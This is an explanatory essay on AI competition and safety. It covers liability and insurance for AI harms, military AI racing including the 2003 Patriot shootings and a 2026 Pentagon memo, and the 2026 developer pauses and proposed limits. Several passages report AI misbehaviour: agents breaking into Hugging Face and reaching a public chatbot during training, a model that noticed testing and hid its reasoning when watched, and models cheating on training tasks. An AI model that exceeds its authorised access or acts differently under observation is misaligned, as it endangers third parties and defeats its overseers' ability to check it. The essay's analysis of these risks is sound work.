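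The table applies the conditions to four harms from AI.

| Harm | Can buyers observe the risk? | Do buyers suffer the harm? | Is it quick and traceable? | Can the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | Often, by checking | Mostly | Usually | Usually |
| Leaked customer data | Rarely before a leak | Yes, along with their own customers | Often, if someone notices | Usually |
| Help to a bioweapon maker | No | No more than anyone else | No | No, if many people die |
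| Loss of control of an agent | Poorly | Sometimes | Depends on the agent | Only if the damage is limited |

The objection holds up well for wrong answers. A programmer whose code keeps failing will try another model, and developers work hard to avoid this. But users don't always dislike a bad answer. Those who tried the flattering version of GPT-4o generally liked it, much as drivers like lenient testing stations. Competition may therefore increase the errors that users enjoy.

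Competition only partly helps prevent data leaks. Business customers care a great deal about leaks and can write penalties into their contracts, but they can't inspect a developer's security themselves. They learn about a weakness mainly when someone exploits it, so a developer with a good record may be careful or just lucky.

Help with a biological weapon meets none of these conditions. An attacker may have consulted a chatbot months before the attack, and if they used a private copy of an open model, the developer has no record of the conversations. Market pressure may even favor weaker filters, because a virologist can switch to a competitor when a strict filter refuses a legitimate question, while customers don't see the attacks that the filter prevents.

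Whether competition makes agents safer depends on who gets hurt and how badly. If an agent deletes its user's files, the user will complain and may leave. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, so customers had less reason to care, though the harm was traceable and OpenAI could afford to pay for it. If an agent disrupted hospitals and banks across a continent, neither the loss of customers nor a lawsuit could make up for the damage. If Anthropic caused $10 trillion of damage and handed over all the cash and short-term investments it held in June 2026, its victims would recover about 1.3% of their losses.

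### What liability and insurance would change

Better liability law could make developers take account of people who are not their customers. In a negligence case, victims usually have to show that the company was not careful enough, which is difficult when the company holds the test records and nobody fully understands the model. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so victims need to prove only that its product caused the harm. That would help a business in Hugging Face's position, but it would do little for victims of an attack that nobody can trace to a particular model.

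Negligence law has one advantage over strict liability: it can strengthen a careful leader's influence on its rivals. If one developer checks every agent's actions before they reach the outside world, a court can treat a rival's failure to do so as careless. Strict liability makes every developer pay for its own accidents, whatever the leader does. Either rule could discourage developers from publishing useful open models, since they would have to pay for harm they can't prevent after release.

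A government could also require developers to carry insurance. In the earlier example, an insurer that covered the $1 billion accident would need to charge at least $20 million a year at a 2% risk and $10 million at 1%. Spending $3 million on the precaution would then lower the company's premium by $10 million a year, and the company would benefit immediately, without an accident or a trial. Insurance also provides money for victims when the damages would bankrupt the company.

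Insurance rewards safer companies only if insurers can tell which ones they are. Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, so an insurer can use that record to set a premium. Insurers have no comparable record for biological attacks or runaway agents, and nobody can yet measure those risks by testing. If they charged careful and careless developers the same premium, neither would save money on insurance by adding a precaution. Insurers also rely on accidents happening at different times, but a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. They would probably limit what they cover, leaving the public to bear the largest losses.

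For harms too large to compensate, a regulator has to require precautions in advance, and somebody has to check that companies take them. If AI developers choose and pay their own outside evaluators, the evaluators may compete for business by being lenient, as the testers did in the emissions studies. For emissions tests, Barahona and colleagues recommend giving each area a single testing company, or assigning drivers to a station and charging them to switch. A regulator could likewise assign evaluators to AI developers. These evaluators would have less reason to please the developers, but they could still grow too close to them, as the FAA did with Boeing.

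## Military competition and the pressure to field systems early

The pressures that can make competition good for safety in ordinary markets are weaker for weapons. Soldiers cannot change suppliers when a weapon proves unreliable, and they may not learn how reliable it is until they use it in war. Warnings about military AI usually combine three claims: that states race to build the most capable AI, that armed forces put AI into service before testing it properly, and that automated systems speed up fighting until people can no longer control it. These claims need separate evidence, because a state can race to build capable AI and still test its weapons thoroughly, and a thoroughly tested weapon can still make fighting too fast for commanders to control.

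### Racing, skipping tests and fighting faster

States seek the best technology partly because a superior force deters attack. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, accepts this reasoning in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), but argues that it neglects accidents. "Error is as important as malevolence," he says in Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018). Deterrence discourages people who mean to do harm, but it doesn't stop software from failing. Rivals also tend to acquire a new technology soon after its invention, and Danzig expects them to spend less on safety than the United States does. A country that leads the race therefore increases the number of complex systems that can fail, including many it doesn't control.

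Whether this competition is an arms race depends on the definition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) uses a definition in which rivals raise military spending by more than 10% a year, compared with a usual 4% or 5%. By one estimate, the United States spent $5 billion on military AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its defence budget, which was far too little to qualify. That figure is now old, but Scharre's preferred term, "security dilemma", does not depend on it. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond, and everyone may end up worse off.

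Scharre also makes the best-known case for the second claim. A military that fears a rival will field a new capability first may skip tests, and its rivals may then do the same. Slow bureaucracy doesn't prevent this, because an organisation can be slow overall and still rush the wrong stage. The American F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to first deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

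Under schedule pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 servicemembers in April 2000. The programme's manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing all the testing they could, so the pressure he described came from a budget rather than a foreign rival.

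Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, developed the third claim in a 2019 article, "When Speed Kills". GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes a talk in which he focused on the speed of autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over choices in battle. Suppose one navy's automated defences react in two seconds while its rival's officers need thirty. If the rival automates too, neither navy has an advantage, but officers on both sides have lost the time they might have used to notice a mistake.

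Speed can also affect the decision to start a war. NTI's *Risky Business* cites Horowitz's point that fighting at machine speed can bring either victory or defeat sooner. A leader who could lose within hours has a reason to strike first. Automated trading has caused a similar problem on stock markets, where prices sometimes plunge within minutes, and regulators now use circuit breakers to halt trading when a price moves too fast. Foreign Policy (2018) noted that battlefields have no such mechanism.

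Horowitz's latest view, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), is more conditional. He argues that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, while a state that doubts this may automate more. He also expects people to trust a new system too much at first and sometimes too little later, so the danger may be greatest when the technology is new. However, armed forces have barely begun to combine modern AI with nuclear weapons, and he concedes that the evidence is not yet enough to settle the question.

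### Why military errors are hard to find and correct

An enemy searches for a weapon's weaknesses and has good reason to hide what it finds until a war. Horowitz warns, for example, that an adversary might hack or deceive an AI system that detects missile launches. Engineers would have to train such a system on simulated data because no large dataset of real nuclear attacks exists.

Even conventional weapons are often tested in easier conditions than they will face in battle. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes trials of the US Navy's Aegis air defence system in which threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell a threat was coming when aircraft left the test range. In July 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, which had Aegis, mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Realistic exercises also need ships, aircraft and people, so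 armed forces cannot run millions of them. By the rule of three, 300 exercises without a failure would show only that a system fails in fewer than 1% of uses.

Armed forces also keep test results secret, so outsiders have little chance to spot a problem. Secrecy can mislead rivals too. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may disagree about who is ahead.

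Developers are seldom held accountable for faulty weapons. Ding counted more than 70 references to the captain in the Pentagon's 153-page report on the Vincennes, and none to RCA, the company that developed Aegis. He explains that military operators usually staff such inquiries and want to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. The Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, although an RCA engineer with combat experience had argued that it should. The crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing.

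Armed forces also tolerate accidents that would put an airline out of business. According to Scharre, more than 5,000 American servicemembers died in accidents unrelated to combat between 2006 and 2020, and accidents made up nearly 32% of all deaths in the services. Some of these accidents are unavoidable, since soldiers have to practise dangerous work. But an organisation that expects accidents may be slower to notice that a new system is causing too many.

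### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify what the radar detects. They also send aircraft a coded signal, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which equipment on friendly aircraft should answer automatically. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, describes it in a 2017 CNAS report as one of the first American systems able to use lethal force with little human oversight.

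Early on 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that as the aircraft began its descent, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. They fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

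The British inquiry found several contributing causes:

- Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered weapons from all over the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been based on the threat from Iraq.
- The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on identifying false alarms.
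- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew depended on a radio link through another battery and had a poor picture of the airspace around them.
- Nobody had loaded the codes for one kind of IFF, which all the coalition's aircraft used.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, and its crew did not know.
- The procedures for returning aircraft did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

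If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its path changed. A person decided to fire, so keeping a human in the loop did not prevent the accident. This supports Danzig's view that human approval offers "little and declining benefit", at least when the human has a minute to decide, limited information, and training that encourages automation bias.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot crew shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Several Patriot radars close together had followed the same aircraft and produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile.

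Ding says that these three incidents made up 25% of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives a rate of 18% and calls it "unacceptable". The figures seem to differ because only Ding's includes the F-16, at which Patriot did not fire. The Arms Control Association reports that Patriot destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, so the two aircraft it shot down were 2 of 11 engagements, or 18%. Adding the F-16 makes 3 of 12, or 25%.

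The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, also investigated and concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy, that its IFF performed poorly, and that operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The board still considered the system a "substantial success" because of the missiles it had destroyed, MIT Technology Review reports. It called the identification problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

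The identification problem had already appeared in training exercises. Testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had not corrected this or told operators about it in training. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had weakened.

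A similar delay had cost lives in 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew that the system lost precision when its computer ran for a long time, and had already written a fix. They did not treat the fix as urgent because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer.

Ding blames the way the Army bought the software. Raytheon, the main contractor, followed a fixed sequence from requirements to design to testing, and soldiers could comment only near the end, when changes were expensive. That explanation fits the evidence better than a race with a foreign power, because many of the faults were years old and the Army had time to fix them. The case is therefore weak evidence that military competition shortens testing, but stronger evidence that armed forces can leave known faults in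 a weapon for years and that a person with a minute to decide is a poor safeguard against them.

### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (quoted in Altmann and Sauer, *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*). The 2023 version does not ban such weapons, but it requires developers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and to test them realistically.

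The newer strategy puts much more weight on speed. In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, calls military AI a race in which "speed wins". Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, the risks of systems that don't reliably do what people intend. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes this memorandum and two others.

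Hegseth gives several orders to put this into practice:

- The department's AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and this ability becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- Officials must remove "blockers", a category that includes obstacles in testing and certification as well as in data sharing, contracting and hiring.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute.
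- The AI office must measure how fast projects deploy their systems and report this every month.
- Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

In a speech that month, Hegseth said the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Delaying a system for testing can be a risk if soldiers need it. But the memorandum calls for monthly figures on speed and sets no minimum amount of testing, so officials are likely to favour speed.

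One of the department's projects is to offer leading AI models to its three million personnel, and the 30-day target may be harmless for a chatbot that helps with paperwork. But another project is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. The memorandum does not exempt these agents from the 30-day target.

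Some of this hurry is justified. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering for the department, thinks it has historically used too little AI. Frequent updates can also make software safer. During the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, the US Air Force planned flights with software from Kessel Run, its own software team, which worked closely with users. When the software struggled with the number of flights, Kessel Run made several repairs within 12 hours. Ding thinks the process that produced Patriot would have made this impossible. Hegseth likewise wants feedback from operators "within days not years".

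Kessel Run, however, tested its fixes in a separate digital copy before using them. Errors were also less serious than they would be with a weapon, since the main danger was that an aircraft would take off without refuelling support and have to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Ding doubts that the method suits systems such as nuclear command. His evidence supports involving soldiers early and fixing faults quickly, but not treating tests as obstacles.

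The memorandum contains the clearest official statement that a government will accept more risk from AI because it believes it is in a race. It shows what the department's leaders want, but not that any unit has fielded an unsafe system as a result, and statutory requirements for testing still apply.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Anthropic opposed the Pentagon's use of AI for purposes including autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Murgia reports that the Trump administration publicly cut ties with the company, which led to a legal fight. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, and Google followed.

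The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions and quickly found other suppliers. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have cost the company business without changing what the military could do. The new requirement for "any lawful use" would make it harder for any supplier to refuse, because a company that insisted on its own limits could not sign a standard contract.

It is less clear whether the rivals accepted terms Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI said it had negotiated its own safeguards, and companies may honestly disagree about which military uses are acceptable. The dispute was also about what the military may do with a model, not how long anyone should test it. The dispute is good evidence that competitors will replace a supplier that refuses, but only indirect evidence that they will lower their testing standards.

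### China's promises and practice

China, the United States, Britain and France have said that they will keep AI out of key decisions about nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should control such weapons. These promises do not cover most military AI, including drones and programs that recommend targets. They might not even prevent a nuclear accident, because a person could still order a launch after an AI system gave a false warning.

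In 1983, a Soviet officer named Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of an American nuclear attack and correctly reported it as a malfunction. Horowitz worries that a future officer in his position might trust an AI system too much to report its warning as false.

American writers often assume that China will test its systems less. The National Security Commission on AI, which advised the US government, predicted that Russia and China would probably field AI after less rigorous testing than the United States. Scharre agrees that both countries care less about safety, but he offers no Chinese test records. His closest evidence is that Russian submarines, like the Soviet ones before them, have had many more accidents than American submarines.

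Some Chinese scholars have written about a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American writers have discussed the same idea as "hyperwar". This suggests that people in both countries take the third claim seriously, but it doesn't show what either military plans to do. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Even if they are right, China could still rush less advanced AI into weapons.

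### Do armed forces insist on reliable weapons?

Armed forces have good reason to test a weapon, since one that fails may kill its users or lose a battle. Scharre acknowledges that they face strong institutional pressure to make equipment robust, and notes that military versions of a product are often bulkier or less convenient because they must withstand harsher conditions. American submariners have a very low accident rate because they follow strict procedures. Horowitz says armed forces are often conservative about new technology.

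This pressure works best for failures that show up in peacetime, when commanders have time to demand repairs. It did not work for Patriot, even though exercises had revealed the problem, partly because the people who bought the system did not have to operate it. Hawley recalls that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings, and that the Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent so much money. Reliability also doesn't remove the danger from speed, because two systems that work as designed can escalate a crisis before anyone intervenes.

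### Does talk of an arms race create one?

Scharre argued in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger for each country is the perception of an AI race, rather than falling behind, because that perception could push everyone to deploy unsafe systems. American claims that speed decides everything could make the perception self-fulfilling by giving Chinese officials a reason to hurry. Scharre therefore wants governments to avoid the phrase "arms race" and to show rivals that they are investing in testing.

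The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. Rivals probably pay more attention to budgets, exercises and new weapons than to speeches. Officials may also exaggerate the urgency mainly to move their own bureaucracy, as Scharre acknowledges. An order such as the January memorandum is harder for a rival to dismiss, because American officials must follow it. More careful language would have few drawbacks, but it would not end a competition that had other causes.

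### The danger of a rival's lead

The strongest argument against slowing down is that an authoritarian state might get ahead. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, and Donald Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" People who believe this can accept that haste is dangerous and still think falling behind is more dangerous, since a state that used AI to coerce others might be impossible to dislodge.

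The case for fielding military AI early depends on how the rival responds. Suppose a country is competing with an authoritarian rival. If both are careful, the rival has a 45% chance of winning, and there is a 10% chance of a disaster that ruins both. If the country hurries alone, each chance becomes 20%. Hurrying has cut the chance that the rival wins by 25 percentage points and raised the chance of disaster by 10, so it makes sense if the rival's victory would be more than 0.4 times as bad as the disaster. But if the rival hurries in response, its chance of winning might be 35% and the chance of disaster 30%. Hurrying has then cut the first chance by only 10 points and raised the second by 20, so it makes sense only if the rival's victory would be more than twice as bad as the disaster. That is hard to believe if the disaster is the loss of human control over AI.

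With the invented figures, haste is again worthwhile if the rival is already hurrying and will not stop. Suppose staying careful would leave a 60% chance that the rival wins and a 20% chance of disaster. Joining the race would change these to 35% and 30%, which is worthwhile at the original threshold of 0.4. The case for haste therefore depends heavily on whether China is already racing, and it is weaker if Rendall and colleagues are right that China is not. They also point out that the United States might race and lose, and that fear of a sudden shift in power could itself start a war.

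A country that needs to lead in AI does not necessarily need to field weapons early. It can invest in chips, researchers and better tests, and keep a system out of service until it works. Scharre thinks rigorous testing is an advantage in the long run, because soldiers can rely on the tested systems. A rival's lead is a more persuasive reason to keep developing AI than to waive tests of military systems, since a weapon that shoots down friendly aircraft doesn't help a country stay ahead.

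## Whether one developer can slow down alone

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in the second half of 2026 while competitors carried on. So the last premise of the argument, that no competitor gains by slowing down alone, is too strong if it means that no company can slow down at all. These cases are more useful as evidence of how much a company can slow down alone and whether its rivals follow.

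### OpenAI's pauses

In August, OpenAI found that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, calls this expensive and admirable, but also reports that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

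OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, six days after the hold ended. MyJoyOnline reported that a few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" about the pace of AI. The hold gave OpenAI time to improve its security, but the company did not wait for an answer to the testers' question.

OpenAI's second pause came in September, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a series of security incidents. In one, an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they give no figure. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Brockman said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects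 during a security sprint, so most presumably continued.

On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns, and that the company spoke of balancing the model's abilities against unauthorised behaviour. Giving up a finished model is costly, but Punto Informatico's *Anche OpenAI propone di limitare la superintelligenza* notes that OpenAI announced more powerful models in the months after its pause.

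OpenAI took all these steps because of problems it found in its own systems. A carmaker might likewise halt production to fix a fault, even if it had no competitors. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits. The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks, but weaker evidence that it would stop for a danger that falls mainly on other people.

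### Anthropic's postponed training run

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a more general slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted developers to improve their models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He had come to this view because AI was starting to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei proposed that each developer admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments then negotiate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which lets others check what the company does but does not slow it down, as Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out. Altman also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI,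 replied "Dario is right" but outlined no specific policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes.

In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. On 30 November, however, Amodei announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision, according to WPXI, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable.

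Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security issues and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. That is about 2% of its staff, though they include some senior technical leaders. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says that Anthropic kept doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up for part of the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that the company also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and two more models on 9 November.

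Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. But METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a year's worth of the earlier progress would take 26 weeks, or 32 with a six-week halt to all work, so Anthropic would still be moving much faster than it did in 2025.

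The six-week delay is also short compared with what Amodei thinks safety research needs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing in September that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

### What restraint cost, and who followed

No leading developer is known to have matched Anthropic's delay. In their statement, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman proposed common limits but did not announce a pause. Google kept releasing models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), it had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October and claimed that the latest, released on 18 November, ranked first on an index of coding agents.

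These dates don't show that Google exploited anyone's pause, since it must have started work on the models well before releasing them. The harm to Anthropic from its delay will also come later. If its next model would have reached customers in the summer of 2027, some of them may leave for a competitor then.

The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, eleven days after they began trading. Tech Trenches notes that the stock also joined MSCI's global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

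Anthropic had already delayed a model for longer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in November, in the largest initial public offering on record.

Restraint can bring some advantages. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi suspects some recruits give this reason to please their new employer. The account also comes from Amodei himself, but it describes a way for one careful company to influence others without any agreement.

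That influence is most likely to work for practices that are easy to adopt, such as letting in an evaluator, which burdens a competitor much less than idling its best researchers for a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that AI companies can choose to pace themselves, and the events of 2026 support him for delays of weeks, or of a few months for a single product. Nobody has tried a delay as long as the one Amodei thinks would help most. Even a determined company would have a limited effect on its own, since in Gan's model a single cautious developer reduces risk about 27% as much as a common rule would.

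### Why outsiders cannot tell who is holding back

Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A company that cannot tell whether its rivals are holding back has little reason to hold back in response.

A rival could confirm that Anthropic had slowed down only if it knew when the company would otherwise have started training. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. The best evidence is the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently chosen to delay a new base model "for more than a month". False statements in a prospectus can lead to legal action, so the delay is probably real. But investors cannot tell from the prospectus whether the engineers were ready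 to start in November.

Watching a company's data centres would not reveal much either. The company can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a busy data centre looks similar in both cases.

Safety work is just as hard to measure. Some of Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes may have closed serious holes and others trivial ones. The 14-day wait doesn't apply to safety work, and the company itself decides what counts as safety work. A tool that finds broken training tasks, for example, could make the next model both less likely to cheat and better at programming.

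Amodei's main remedy is an embedded evaluator with a desk, a badge and a company computer, who could talk directly to employees. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluator's findings but could not suppress them for being unfavourable. METR's review shows that such access can be useful, because it produced an independent estimate that Anthropic was speeding up during the months when Amodei was calling for a slowdown.

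Companies have given evaluators less access than they promised. thezvi writes that companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property. The Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) quotes Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, who asks whether companies will grant access in a way that keeps evaluators independent and notes that companies want to choose their own evaluators.

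### Four candidates for a common rule

A rule that applied to all companies would remove the disadvantage of being the only careful one. By December 2026, governments and companies had agreed on or proposed four arrangements that might lead to such a rule.

| Arrangement | What it asks of developers | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue, 25 September | Nothing yet | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
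| Pachocki's thresholds, 22 November | Stay below an agreed level of capability until monitoring improves | Not specified |
| Amodei's waiting period, 30 November | Wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build its successors | A federal agency, if Congress passes a law |

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the Accord (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Auditors could make the companies' claims easier to check, but none of the measures in the table's second row requires a company to slow down.

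Pachocki's proposal would limit capability directly. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he suggests measuring how well a model predicts text after pre-training. A tester gives the model text it has not seen and records the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. The score is

log-perplexity = −(average of log p),

so a lower score means better predictions. On OpenAI's own test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and a later model with a score of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor what models are thinking.

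He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Companies also use different test texts. OpenAI tests on its own private code, so outsiders cannot verify its scores.

A more serious weakness, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that the score leaves out improvements made after pre-training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores even though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Pachocki would therefore add other measurements, but developers would have to agree on those too.

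Amodei's waiting period addresses a different danger, a cycle in which each model helps build a stronger one faster than people can study it. Suppose a developer needs 100 days to build its next model with the help of its current one. It then finishes a better model that would speed up the work. The table shows how long the following model takes if the developer must keep using the old model until the waiting period ends.

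| Wait | New helper is 1.25 times as fast | New helper is twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 days | 50 days |
| 14 days | 83 days | 57 days |
| 60 days | 92 days | 80 days |
| 90 days | 98 days | 95 days |

A 90-day wait adds 18 days to the development cycle if the new model is a modest improvement and 45 days if it doubles the pace of development. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes little to its own development, and grows as AI contributes more. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. By the same calculation, Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait adds only three to seven days.

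The rule would apply only to a model significantly more powerful than the last, so a company might avoid it by making several small improvements unless the agency added them up. Amodei also wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards have improved too. This is close to Pachocki's idea, except that a regulator would set the levels. Altman and Brockman leave open what role governments would play.

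None of these rules would bind Chinese developers. The US–China dialogue might eventually produce one that does. So far, the two governments have agreed to talk and the American side has announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei thinks a limit on self-improving AI is barely achievable, and compares it to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles in the 1970s. A limit on AI would be harder to verify, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show which model a company's researchers are using.

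### Cartels, marketing and China

If the leading AI companies agree to build new models more slowly, they also save money on training and can charge for their current models longer. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals, so Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules would let developers with many lawyers shut out newcomers. He also criticizes Amodei for discussing at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control it.

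In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit itself. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders sincerely believe their warnings. They may, but sincere people can still write rules that favour their own company. UA.News reports that a draft bill promoted by Anthropic leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok answers that this debate is public, whereas companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight.

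How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. If it applies only to the most capable models, a small company is exempt until it catches up with the leaders. The rule would look less like a cartel agreement if a public agency set the thresholds, any newcomer with adequate safeguards could pass them, and the companies had no part in deciding who qualified.

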